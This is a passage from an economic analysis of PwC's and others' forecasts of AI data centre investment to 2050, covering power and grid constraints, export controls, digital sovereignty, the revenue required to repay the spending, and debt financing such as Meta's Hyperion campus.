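The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That equals a constant draw of 55 gigawatts (author's calculation). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, reports that data centres' electricity use grew 17% in 2025 and that use by AI-focused data centres grew 50%. Total electricity demand worldwide grew only 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

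The IEA has barely changed its projection of data centre electricity use in 2030. *Energy demand from AI*, part of a 2025 IEA report, put it at 945 TWh, and the IEA's April 2026 figure was 950 TWh. Its latest *World Energy Outlook* raised the figure to roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Spending on data centres has risen much faster than the electricity the IEA expects them to use, probably partly because each megawatt of newer chips costs more. The IEA thinks shortages of equipment and chips have made very fast growth before 2030 less likely.

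The projection could still be too high or too low. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

Even 1,000 TWh would be about 3% of world electricity demand. The harder problem is delivering hundreds of megawatts to one site within a couple of years. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *Data centers and AI*, a news article about the *World Energy Outlook*, that 93 large AI data centres under construction will need around 50 GW, or more than 500 MW each on average.

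O'Sullivan also reports that the IEA expects 120 GW of new data centre capacity by the end of the decade, over three-quarters of it for AI servers. If that figure includes power for cooling, about 100 GW of it is for computing equipment, based on Lee and Greenbaum's ratio of 1.2 to 1. PwC's forecast implies about $1 trillion of spending on buildings from 2026 to 2030, which would pay for about 90 GW at $11 million per megawatt (author's calculations). So PwC's forecast to 2030 does not appear to need more power than the IEA expects data centres to get.

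Electricity is a bigger problem for the faster forecasts. At Lee and Greenbaum's prices, their spending path would add roughly 110 GW of AI capacity in new buildings by 2030, while the IEA's figures allow for somewhat more than 75 GW on the same basis (author's calculation). Companies following that path would have to find a lot of extra power or pay considerably more for each megawatt.

### Waiting for a connection

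A data centre takes two or three years to build. The equipment that connects it to the grid can take longer, as O'Sullivan's figures show.

| Item | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 2–3 years |
| Power transformer | 2–4 years, up to 5 for the largest |
| High-voltage line or substation | about twice as long as a data centre |
| Grid expansion plan | 10–15 years |

O'Sullivan writes that transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, used to arrive in six to twelve months. These delivery times are only a rough guide, because O'Sullivan gives no source and does not say which countries they describe. But PwC also reports waits of several years for transformers, and the IEA agrees that energy infrastructure takes longer to build than data centres.

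Requests for power overstate the shortage to some extent. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres would need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. The 50 GW equals the total for the 93 large AI sites under construction worldwide. Many of the British proposals will presumably never go ahead. The IEA notes that developers also tend to request larger connections than they need at first, because they install servers gradually.

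Speculative connection requests can still delay serious ones if the grid operator has to process them in the order they arrive. The IEA recommends reforming the queues and suggests faster connections for data centres that agree to use less power when electricity is short. This would let some sites open without waiting for new power lines.

Electricity demand in the United States will grow by close to 2% a year until 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. The IEA doesn't expect demand in the European Union to return to its 2021 level before 2028. The EU supplied more electricity in 2021 than it does now, which suggests that a shortage of grid connections where developers want to build limits its data centres more than the overall supply of power does.

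### Power plants beside data centres

Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. That equals 13% to 23% of the 120 GW of new capacity it expects (author's calculation). Satellite images show that only about a fifth of the planned American projects have begun clearing land or building.

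An on-site power plant has to keep supplying power when a generator fails and follow sudden changes in demand. Servers in an AI data centre can repeatedly raise or lower their power use by more than half of the site's capacity within a second. Batteries can smooth these swings, and the IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. The agency estimates that developers need to install 30% to 70% more gas generation than the data centre uses.

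The additional generators are cheap compared with the chips. At Lee and Greenbaum's price of $2,500 per kilowatt, the generators would add $75 million to $175 million to the cost of a 100 MW site. The site's computing equipment would cost about $2.2 billion, or $37 million for each month of a five-year life. Excluding fuel, the generators would be worth buying if chips the owner already has could start running two to five months earlier as a result (author's calculation). Lee and Greenbaum conclude that on-site power would barely change total AI investment, because power is a small part of it.

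But more spending cannot quickly fix a shortage of gas turbines. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas will necessarily get large numbers of data centres running sooner. The United States is particularly exposed to the shortage because gas will provide about 60% of its data centres' electricity by 2030, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). AI companies looking into off-grid power plants have also run into difficulties, according to *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids* (Udinmwen, 2026).

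Nuclear power will come too late to help this decade. O'Sullivan lists a 960 MW small-reactor project for Amazon and 500 MW for Google by 2035, but doesn't expect such reactors before the 2030s.

### How a delay becomes lost spending

Lee and Greenbaum use "elongation" to mean the growing gap between when companies commit money and when the computing capacity starts operating. They distinguish delays that only postpone spending from delays that eventually reduce it. The 200 MW campus that Van Nieuwerburgh priced at $8.2 billion shows how the first kind can lead to the second.

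1. The developer starts a $2.2 billion building, orders transformers and applies for a grid connection.
2. The transformers arrive two years late. The building is ready, but the computers would have no power.
3. The tenant postpones most of the $5.6 billion of equipment, because chips lose value in storage. Capex falls this year and rises later.
4. The developer pays interest for two more years before the campus earns anything. Its lenders have to wait longer too, and a customer that has promised to pay for the capacity does not know when it will get it.
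5. If many projects are late at once, investors start to doubt that AI revenue will arrive in time to repay them. They charge more for loans or stop lending, and companies shrink or cancel their next projects.

The first four steps are Lee and Greenbaum's base case, in which companies eventually build nearly everything they planned. Microsoft's $5 billion cut to its forecast in October 2026 fits this case, since it was caused by late deliveries rather than weak demand. The fifth step is their stress case. In May 2026 they thought the industry was closer to the base case, "though the buffer is not wide".

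Delays alone would reduce PwC's total only slightly. If annual spending stayed at $800 billion for two extra years and then followed PwC's path two years late, the total through 2050 would fall by about $2 trillion, or 6%. Cancellations would remove far more spending, because they also eliminate later purchases of replacement equipment. Cancelling the $8.2 billion campus would remove $25 billion of spending over 20 years if its owner would otherwise have replaced the equipment every five years (author's calculations). Some of that spending would still happen if the company built elsewhere.

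PwC treats capital and power as separate questions and is confident about capital. In the stress case, however, a long enough power shortage could make investors unwilling to lend, so the supply of capital depends partly on how quickly power companies can connect new sites. The IEA also warns that technology companies can no longer pay for data centres from their own resources alone, so the pace of building will depend on investor sentiment.

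### Power after 2030

PwC says that electricity is the binding constraint in every scenario it examined. That is much more plausible for the next few years than for the 2040s, when most of the spending it forecasts is for replacing chips in data centres that already have a power connection.

PwC publishes no capacity figures, but its spending estimates allow a rough calculation. It expects spending in 2050 of about $126 billion on buildings and $1.67 trillion on equipment. At $11 million per megawatt, the spending on buildings would pay for about 11 GW of new capacity. If owners replace a fifth of their equipment each year, the spending on equipment implies total world capacity of about 250 GW at $27 million per megawatt, or 500 GW at $15 million (author's calculation). JLL expects 200 GW in 2030.

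Capacity would then grow by only 1% to 5% a year after 2030, whereas data centres' electricity use is growing by about 15% a year until 2030. Most power companies could manage that slower growth, although a few popular locations might still run short. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects a further fourfold increase by 2027. Denser servers can force owners to upgrade a building's wiring and cooling, but owners can install them without needing more power from the grid if they leave part of the building empty.

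The IEA thinks demand could be higher after 2030, once manufacturers have caught up. PwC's forecast does not depend on that, but its faster-adoption scenario, which adds $18 trillion, probably does.

### Local opposition

People who live near proposed data centres object to higher electricity bills, pollution and the loss of land. The IEA describes public acceptance as a growing problem. Data centres can lower electricity prices where a grid has spare capacity, because more customers share its fixed costs. But a large new data centre often needs new power lines, and other customers may have to pay for them if it opens late or uses less power than its developer promised.

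Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centers in the United States, counted at least 75 projects worth $130 billion that were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Not all of that investment is necessarily lost, because a delayed project may open a year later and a company that loses one site may build on another. The project values also cover several years of spending. Four such quarters would total $520 billion, more than the roughly $384 billion that the United States would spend in all of 2026 if it had 48% of PwC's world total. Depending on what it includes, the $130 billion would pay for from about 3 GW of complete AI campuses to about 12 GW of buildings alone (author's calculations).

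Developers planned to start $160 billion of American data centre projects in the fourth quarter of 2026, despite opponents' efforts to halt, pause or ban construction, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*. Planned starts can also be delayed, so the $160 billion is no more certain than the $130 billion.

Amsterdam banned new data centres in 2025, citing a shortage of land and grid capacity, and PwC regards the ban as typical of Europe's problems. Ireland is moving towards approving sites only if developers help to pay for the grid and use renewable power. Such restrictions tend to move investment elsewhere, and PwC sees the Nordic countries as an alternative because their electricity is 40% to 50% cheaper than in the rest of Europe. One city's ban would make little difference to the world total, but similar bans across many American states would be much harder to avoid, because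 PwC expects almost half of all spending to take place in the United States.

PwC includes community consent among the forces that determine where data centres go, but none of the six regression variables it names measures that consent. Residents may also stop some of the planned projects used in PwC's forecast to 2030.

### Tighter export controls

PwC's two geopolitical scenarios change the supply of chips and the location of computing, but not its assumptions about AI adoption. The table shows total capex from 2026 to 2050 in each scenario. The amounts marked "about" are the author's calculations, as are the percentages for the Americas, the United States and Europe, and those for Asia-Pacific and Africa under export controls.

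| Region | Central | Tighter export controls | Digital sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | $16.5 trillion | $13.8 trillion (−16%) | $13.7 trillion (−17%) |
| – United States | $15.1 trillion | not published | about $12.2 trillion (−19%) |
| Asia-Pacific | $8.2 trillion | $6.4 trillion (−22%) | about $8.8 trillion (+7%) |
| Europe | $5.6 trillion | $4.3 trillion (−23%) | little change |
| Middle East | $1.1 trillion | about $0.8 trillion (−29%) | $1.0 trillion |
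| Africa | $255 billion | $193 billion (−24%) | $284 billion (+12%) |
| World | $31.6 trillion | $25.5 trillion (−19%) | $29.5 trillion (−7%) |

In the export-control scenario, existing US-China restrictions escalate to the worst level of a trade war and stay there. Many countries find it harder to buy advanced GPUs. Other governments retaliate by restricting critical raw materials, which disrupts chipmaking everywhere. CPUs remain easy to get because more suppliers make them, so ordinary cloud data centres are affected less than AI ones.

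Annual spending falls to roughly $550 billion by 2030, about half the central forecast, and recovers as companies find other suppliers. By 2050 it is 8% above the central forecast because the market is still catching up. Most of the loss probably comes after 2030, although PwC calls the impact severe in the near term. If spending falls in a straight line to 2030 and the gap then closes steadily, the shortfall is $1.4 trillion by 2030 and about $4.5 trillion afterwards. The total is slightly less than PwC's $6.1 trillion, and annual spending does not return to the central path until about 2047 (author's calculation).

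The Middle East loses the largest share because Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates plan to import large numbers of GPUs and run AI for customers abroad. China has one of the largest national losses. Taiwan, Japan, Singapore and Germany do better because they have important roles in making chips. Germany supplies precision equipment and materials. Africa buys few advanced chips, but it has few other sources when equipment becomes scarce.

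The Americas account for $2.7 trillion of the lost spending, more than any other region, which PwC attributes to the number of GPUs in American plans. This loss is harder to explain, because the United States would not stop its own companies from buying American-designed chips, and chips that can't go to China could go to customers waiting elsewhere. GPUs would become scarce in the Americas only if retaliation reduced the number of chips the world can make. The size of the loss therefore depends more on raw materials and factories than on the export controls themselves.

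A chip shortage would also raise prices, as it did for H100 rentals in 2026. If chips became much more expensive, spending would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of chips sold. And if half of the planned spending disappeared for lack of GPUs, many data centres would probably have spare power, which is hard to reconcile with PwC's claim that power is the binding constraint in every scenario.

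Parts of this scenario already existed in 2026. The United States was restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and the IEA reported in April that trade restrictions had affected critical minerals for power electronics and batteries for data centres. It also expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last at least until the end of 2027. Capex had kept rising despite these limits. To cut world spending in half, governments would have to impose much stronger restrictions and keep them in place for years while companies lobbied against them and looked for ways around them.

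PwC does not model a war, although the IEA reports that data centres have already been targets in conflict zones. The Middle East grows fastest in PwC's central scenario, but a conflict there had set off an energy crisis by April 2026. Fighting in the region could deter investors even if chips remained easy to buy.

### Digital sovereignty

In the second scenario, demand for computing stays about the same, but governments and regulated industries become less willing to use foreign data centres for essential work. Oxford Economics divided demand into work that has to run inside the country (public services, banking, healthcare and a small amount of government AI training) and everything else, which can still move to wherever it is cheapest.

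If data has to stay in the country, countries that buy a lot of computing from abroad must build more of their own. India, Vietnam, Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand gain, while Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan, Australia and South Korea lose some foreign customers. Africa's gain comes first from cloud storage and later from AI. Europe's total spending hardly changes because its rules already keep much of its data at home, but the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Poland gain at the expense of Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany. In the Gulf, Kuwait and Oman gain while Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates lose.

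The United States loses about $2.9 trillion, because much of the work it does for foreign customers moves to those customers' own countries. Brazil, Chile and Canada gain a little.

PwC's figures for this scenario imply that total investment falls by about $2.1 trillion, even though demand is supposed to be broadly unchanged. The United States and the Middle East lose about $3 trillion between them, and other regions gain only about $0.9 trillion (author's calculation). PwC nevertheless says the scenario would redistribute investment rather than reduce it.

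PwC does not explain this. Part of the reason may be that the essential work in the model runs largely on CPUs, which cost less than GPUs, and that buildings are cheaper in some of the countries that gain. But each country needs its own spare capacity and cannot lend it to another at night, so dividing the same work among more countries usually requires more equipment. Digital sovereignty could therefore plausibly raise total spending.

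Government programmes could raise spending further, because they create new demand as well as moving existing demand. Japan is among the losers in PwC's sovereignty scenario, even though it plans a large expansion of its data centres. The Philippines, which has its own AI plan, is among the winners. PwC's press release says that "sovereign AI strategies are accelerating investment in Europe and the Middle East", but in the scenario Europe barely changes and the Middle East declines. The press release describes governments paying for AI capacity, while the scenario covers only customers moving their computing work back to their own countries.

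PwC estimates that about 30% of computing work already has to stay in or near a particular place, and that this share is growing quickly. The central scenario presumably includes some of that growth, so the extra effect of stricter rules depends on a baseline that PwC has not published.

PwC expects a more divided world to combine elements of both scenarios, but it gives no total for that case. Subtracting both reductions would leave $23.4 trillion. If export controls also cut the slower-adoption total by 19%, it would fall from $22 trillion to about $18 trillion (author's calculations). The cut might be smaller, because companies that wanted fewer GPUs would suffer less from a shortage of them. Even so, PwC's own assumptions could produce a total below $22 trillion.

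## Whether AI revenue can pay for the spending

PwC's model forecasts global spending on data centres but not what their owners will earn from them. PwC acknowledges in the Outlook that AI revenue would have to keep rising for decades. Shortages of power or chips can delay spending for years, but too little profit would leave spending further below the forecast, because owners would stop replacing their equipment.

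### How to work out the revenue needed

An investor who buys equipment has to recover its price, plus a return, while the equipment is still useful. The annuity formula gives the equal yearly sum that achieves this:

A = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

A is the cash needed each year, C is the cost of the asset, r is the required annual return and n is the asset's useful life in years.

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion and divide it as PwC does for 2026, with $700 billion for equipment and $300 billion for buildings. Suppose also that the equipment lasts five years, the buildings last 20, and investors want a 10% return. The equipment then has to bring in $185 billion a year and the buildings $35 billion, or $220 billion in total. Recovering the cost with no return would take $155 billion a year.

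These sums are what remains after running costs such as electricity and salaries, so revenue has to be higher. The table shows how much higher if owners keep half or a third of their revenue after these costs (author's calculations).

| Life of equipment | Cash needed each year | Revenue if owners keep half | Revenue if owners keep a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $256 billion | $512 billion | $768 billion |
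| 5 years | $220 billion | $440 billion | $660 billion |
| 6 years | $196 billion | $392 billion | $588 billion |

Investors who accepted a 6% return instead of 10% would need $192 billion a year with equipment that lasts five years. Lowering the return by those four percentage points matters about as much as extending chip life by one year. The share of revenue that owners keep matters much more and is harder to predict, because it depends on how fiercely they compete.

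The same formula gives a rough estimate of the revenue PwC's forecast requires. Its central scenario implies about $4.75 trillion of spending from 2026 to 2030, including about $3.7 trillion for equipment. In 2031 those data centres would need to generate about $1.1 trillion of cash, or $2.2 trillion of revenue if owners keep half. If AI's share is the same as in McKinsey's forecast, about $1.7 trillion of that revenue would have to come from AI. By 2050 the total revenue required would be about $5 trillion a year in today's money. If the world economy grows 2.5% a year, that total would rise from about 1.6% of world output in 2031 to 2.2% in 2050 (author's calculations).

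### Bain's $6 trillion a year

The consulting firm Bain & Company published a much higher estimate in September 2026. The AI industry will need about $6 trillion of revenue a year by 2031, according to Bain's estimate, which Dina (2026) reports in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*. Bain expects annual spending on AI infrastructure, including upgrades to existing equipment, to reach $1.5 trillion by then. It gets the $6 trillion by assuming that this spending will be about 25% of revenue, as capital spending has tended to be at cloud companies.

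Bain thinks existing kinds of AI product could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year. Consumers would account for $200 billion to $400 billion of this through subscriptions and advertising, and businesses for the rest. That leaves at least $4.2 trillion a year to come from other sources.

Bain's $4.2 trillion is the additional annual revenue that the industry must be earning by 2031. Eisenhammer (2026), in *AI’s race to transform the world before the money runs out*, a Reuters analysis published on 3 October, wrote that companies needed to find it "in the next five years", which could be read as a five-year total. The title of Bain's article, Quinn's *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (2026), adds to the confusion by attaching the $6 trillion to the construction. Bain separately forecasts $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion of cumulative spending on new capacity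 by 2030.

A year earlier, Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) had estimated that $2 trillion a year would be needed by 2030, $800 billion more than identifiable sources could provide. It expected annual capex of about $500 billion, also 25% of revenue. The revenue requirement tripled in the later study because Bain's spending forecast tripled. Its estimate of what identifiable sources could provide changed much less, from $1.2 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.8 trillion.

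Bain identifies some possible sources of the missing $4.2 trillion. Chatbots that carry advertising and replace much of web search could add $100 billion to $200 billion or more. Self-driving vehicles and industrial automation could add $400 billion, and robots and simulations for research and manufacturing could add $900 billion. With $200 billion from chatbots, the total is about $1.5 trillion. The other $2.7 trillion, 45% of all the revenue required, would have to come from products whose revenue Bain cannot yet estimate, such as AI-designed drugs and new battery materials (author's calculation).

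The 25% rule is a weak point in the estimate. Applying it to PwC's $1.1 trillion of spending in 2030 gives required revenue of $4.4 trillion, twice the result of the annuity formula. A mature cloud company can hold its capex to a quarter of revenue because it already has its customers. A growing industry buys equipment for customers it expects to have later, so its capex can far exceed 25% of revenue without being a bad investment. Bain's $6 trillion is the revenue at which AI would look like an established cloud business, but investors could earn a reasonable return on considerably less.

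### Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.55 trillion for the United States

Van Nieuwerburgh's method is closer to the annuity calculation. He has revised his paper twice since the March 2026 draft that put the cost of American projects at $8.2 trillion.

| Version | Investment, 2025–2032 | New capacity running by 2032 | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | $10.3 trillion | 183 GW | $3.725 trillion |
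| October 2026 | nearly $9 trillion | 188 GW | $3.55 trillion |

The September draft included money spent before 2033 on another 118 GW that would open later. The October revision leaves out later proposals and allows for cancelled and smaller projects, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026).

The $3.55 trillion is the revenue the data centres would have to earn each year once they were all fully in operation, not a forecast of sales in 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes a 10% return before any effect of borrowing, a six-year life for computing equipment, and owners who keep half of their revenue after running costs. The required revenue rises to $5.38 trillion if owners keep only a third, or to $5.7 trillion if the equipment lasts only three years.

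The annuity formula comes close to these results. For $9 trillion of spending, with two-thirds in equipment and the rest in assets that last 20 years, it gives $3.5 trillion if the equipment lasts six years and $5.5 trillion if it lasts three. At five years, the middle of PwC's range, it gives about $3.9 trillion (author's calculations). The arithmetic is therefore sound, and any serious disagreement has to be about how much gets built. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States alone to spend far more by 2032 than PwC does, so the spending PwC forecasts would require much less revenue than his.

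American data centres also serve customers abroad, so not all of the $3.55 trillion has to come from the US economy. Still, the sum equals about 12% of current US output.

### What AI companies earn now

AI revenue is still small compared with any of these requirements. Optimistic estimates put worldwide generative AI revenue at $30 billion to $55 billion in 2025, according to CoStar. The investor Tunguz, in *The 4 trillion dollar AI data center debt wave*, put AI revenue at roughly $150 billion in September 2026 and calculated that it would have to reach $1.35 trillion within five years.

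The table shows how fast revenue would have to grow from $150 billion in 2026 to meet each requirement. The growth rates are the author's calculations, except for Tunguz's 55%.

| Requirement | Revenue needed each year | By | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunguz | $1.35 trillion | 2031 | 55% |
| PwC's spending, AI share only | $1.7 trillion | 2031 | 63% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, US only | $3.55 trillion | 2032 | 69% |
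| Bain, 2026 | $6 trillion | 2031 | 109% |

Some AI companies are growing faster than any of these rates. Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion in the coming years. Eisenhammer reports that this is more than 100 times its 2025 revenue, which puts that revenue below $5.2 billion. During 2026 its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was rumoured to be around $60 billion, according to interest.co.nz. If the rumour is right, sales have grown more than elevenfold, although comparing a recent pace with a full year's total exaggerates the growth somewhat. At that pace, $518 billion would be less than nine years of revenue.

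Cloud companies are growing quickly too, and from a much larger base. Tunguz puts annual growth at 37% for Amazon's cloud business, 43% for Microsoft's Azure and 82% for Google Cloud. Azure's growth had risen to 48% by the quarter ending in September.

However, cloud revenue and AI developers' revenue overlap. If a customer pays an AI developer $20 and the developer pays a cloud company $12 to run the model, the two companies report a total of $32 in revenue, but only $20 came from the customer. The combined figure is even more misleading when the developer pays with investors' money. interest.co.nz describes chipmakers that invest in AI developers, which then buy their chips, and cloud companies that fund the start-ups that rent their servers. Only spending by final customers can repay the investment in the long run, and cloud growth overstates how fast that spending is rising.

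The main uncertainty is how soon growth will slow. If AI revenue doubled every year, it would reach $4.8 trillion in 2031, not far short of Bain's requirement. If it doubled in 2027 and then grew by 70%, 50%, 35% and 25%, it would reach $1.3 trillion (author's calculation with invented growth rates). Even this slower growth would be exceptional in most industries. It would roughly meet Tunguz's requirement, but would fall about a quarter short of the revenue needed to support PwC's forecast and meet only about a fifth of Bain's requirement.

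Tunguz puts the world market for business software at $1.4 trillion and expects total IT spending of $9 trillion in 2030. The $1.7 trillion in AI revenue required to support PwC's forecast would be about a fifth of that IT spending, and Bain's $6 trillion would be two-thirds. AI companies could earn $1.7 trillion partly by taking over existing software budgets. They would have to earn $6 trillion by also charging for work that companies now pay people to do, or for products and services that aren't yet available.

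### Whether AI is making the economy more productive

Customers will keep paying more for AI only if it is worth more to them. For businesses, that mostly means producing more with the same staff, or the same amount with fewer. In August 2026 the bank JP Morgan wrote that broad productivity gains in the United States "remain elusive", according to Eisenhammer. The bank estimated that American productivity would have to grow by 3% to 5% a year for ten years to justify Nvidia's share price. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, expects 1.75%.

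JP Morgan's figure is a yearly growth rate, not a revenue requirement. At that rate, output per hour after ten years would be 13% to 37% higher than in the official forecast (author's calculation). The figure is a test of Nvidia's share price, not of whether data centres are profitable. Nvidia's shares could lose half their value while its customers kept buying the same number of chips.

Estimates of how much the AI boom is adding to the economy do not help to show whether the investment will pay off. A data centre that ends up half empty adds as much to GDP during construction as one that fills up. Columbia Business School, for example, quotes Van Nieuwerburgh as saying that the United States would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers". Oxford Economics, which built PwC's model, estimates that AI investment and the wealth it has created may explain about a third of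 recent American growth, according to SimCorp's *The price of the AI buildout*.

Evidence from individual companies is more encouraging. Bain reported in 2025 that leading companies had raised operating profits by 10% to 25% over two years by using AI throughout their main work. It also found that most companies were still experimenting and content with modest gains. Bain sells advice on adopting AI, and early adopters may be better managed in other ways.

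Employers may also be saving on wages. Eisenhammer reports that Stanford researchers found employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower in jobs exposed to AI than in jobs that are hard for AI to do. If AI caused that gap, some of the money once spent on junior staff could now pay for AI. Overall employment has stayed strong, so any saving is still small.

The lack of a visible productivity boom is weaker evidence against AI than it may seem, because the industry is still too small to affect the statistics much. If customers gained $2 of value for every $1 they paid, their net gain on $150 billion of AI spending would be about 0.1% of world output (author's calculation), which could easily fail to show up in national statistics. The effects of an industry earning several trillion dollars a year would be clearly visible, so if AI revenue is going to meet the larger requirements, productivity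 growth should rise clearly by the early 2030s.

### Borrowing to keep building

Until AI revenue catches up, the companies have to pay for construction from other sources. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations.

A company can report healthy profits even when its free cash flow is negative. Suppose it takes in $100 billion from its operations and spends $120 billion on equipment that it expects to last six years. Its free cash flow is minus $20 billion, so it may need to borrow, but it deducts only $20 billion of depreciation from its profit in the first year.

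Van Nieuwerburgh expects the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. EconoTimes puts the gap at $93.4 billion. The gap is a reason to doubt that spending can keep doubling, but these companies can easily borrow enough to cover it. Meta's debt at the end of 2025, for example, was 25% of its capital at book value and 4% at market value.

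Much of the debt belongs to other companies. Morgan Stanley expected outside investors to supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion in spending it forecast for 2025 to 2028. About $800 billion would come from private credit, or loans from investment funds rather than banks or the public bond market. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the credit rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets. That is more than the roughly $460 billion of direct debt that Moody's identified at the largest technology companies, according to SimCorp.

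Banks are more involved than the name "private credit" suggests. 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%* cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that about $1.4 trillion of debt has gone into such arrangements, with banks holding roughly half.

### Meta's Hyperion project

Hyperion, Meta's planned 2 GW campus in Louisiana, is an example of these arrangements. Meta, originally the sole owner, sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion from bond investors in October 2025. The project is worth about $30 billion, so debt covers 90% of it.

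A network of special-purpose companies, which exist only for this project, owns the campus and owes the $27 billion. Each company's legal structure keeps its assets separate if one of the partners goes bankrupt. Because Meta owns only a minority of the venture, it does not have to count the debt as its own.

The lenders wanted steady payments until the bonds mature in 2049, while Meta wanted to be able to leave if its needs changed. As a compromise, Meta backed its four-year leases with a guarantee. If Meta gives up part of the campus when a lease ends, the owners offer that part for sale, and Meta pays the difference if it sells for less than an agreed minimum. In a made-up example, with a minimum of $20 billion and a sale price of $14 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion.

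Meta will therefore have to pay either rent or, if the sale price is too low, the guarantee. Under American accounting rules it currently records neither as a liability, but Beignet's bonds yield 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow in its own name. The difference adds more than $5 billion of interest over the life of the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this cost because investors value it as a software company with few physical assets, and a higher share price is worth far more than the extra interest.

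Projects with high debt can absorb only small falls in value or income. If a project with 90% debt loses 10% of its value, its owners lose everything they put in. According to 许, Hyperion's expected income is about 1.15 times its debt payments, so a fall in income of more than 13% would leave too little to cover them (author's calculation). Meta's guarantee protects Hyperion's lenders as long as the company can honour it. Lenders to projects with weaker tenants have less protection, and a general fall in demand for AI would hurt many tenants at once.

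The $30 billion also appears to leave out most of the computers. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a 2 GW campus would cost about $26 billion for buildings and power connections and $56 billion for equipment (author's calculation). He finds that outside lenders mostly pay for buildings, while hyperscalers mostly buy the equipment themselves. Lenders' willingness to finance buildings is therefore only modest support for PwC's forecast, in which equipment makes up most of the spending and nearly all of it by 2050. Some companies have begun to borrow against GPUs, as airlines do against aircraft, but GPUs lose their value much faster.

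### Whether the revenue will arrive in time

Optimists think revenue will catch up mainly because AI sales are already growing faster than needed to meet most of the requirements, and because AI may speed up its own development. Eisenhammer reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, said in August 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, was a "key part of the investment thesis". If it works, companies could sell products by 2031 that nobody can price today, and they would need such products to make up Bain's missing $2.7 trillion.

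Anthropic's economists modelled how much AI could raise economic growth in 2030. They assume growth of 2% without AI. AI raises it to 2.4% in a modest scenario, 5.4% in a substantial one and 15.4% in an extreme one. In an economy the size of the United States, the additional output in that year alone would be about $120 billion, $1 trillion or $4 trillion (author's calculation). In the modest scenario, it would be very hard to earn trillions from AI without taking the money from other industries. In the substantial scenario, a few years of growth would be enough to supply that money. The economists did not say how likely each scenario is.

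The scenarios in Wachter and Wachter's model cover a similarly wide range. Additional growth totals 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030, and AI makes up 8% to 39% of the economy. But Wachter and Wachter infer these gains from the investment itself, so their model cannot show that the investment will be profitable.

Even if AI greatly boosts growth, the gains might not reach the owners of data centres, who also need AI to stay reasonably expensive. AI prices have been falling about 13-fold a year, and if rival companies all have capable models, competition will give customers much of the benefit through lower prices. Self-improving AI could reduce the owners' returns further by helping competitors catch up, or increase them if the leading company pulls far enough ahead to charge what it likes.

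Sceptics mostly accept that AI will be useful but doubt that the revenue will come soon enough. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge University, told Reuters that earlier revolutionary technologies usually took 10 to 50 years to affect productivity. Companies had to reorganise their work before they could benefit. PwC assumes that AI equipment lasts four to six years.

A delay in revenue raises the amount owners need each year afterward. On the $1 trillion investment described earlier, owners need $220 billion a year if customers start paying at once. If the equipment stands idle for the first year, they need $282 billion in each remaining year. After two idle years, they need $385 billion, 75% more than with no delay (author's calculation, using the annuity formula). Most of the increase comes from the equipment, which by then has only three years left to earn revenue, while the buildings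 have 18.

Owners can avoid most of that cost by waiting to buy chips until they have customers, and in 2026 they have more customers than they can serve. Van Nieuwerburgh answers that a shortage can keep prices high today but doesn't show what prices will be once all the data centres under construction have opened. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) took a position between the two sides. It forecast cumulative capital spending of nearly $4 trillion by 2030 and cumulative AI revenue of just under $2 trillion, with annual revenue overtaking annual spending in about 2032. It expected companies to take a decade or more to break even, then earn far more than they had invested.

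Even if AI eventually earns everything its backers expect, late revenue could leave spending over the 25 years below PwC's estimate. Owners who had to wait until the mid-2030s for a profit would probably keep their old chips longer and order fewer new ones. Fewer purchases in 2031 would also mean fewer replacements in 2036.

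## Comparisons with past investment booms and past forecasts

Investors built railways and telecoms networks ahead of demand too, and both booms ended with owners cutting back sharply. PwC cites past booms mainly to show how large its forecast is. The Outlook opens with railways, electrification and the internet, and claims the AI infrastructure cycle "dwarfs all three".

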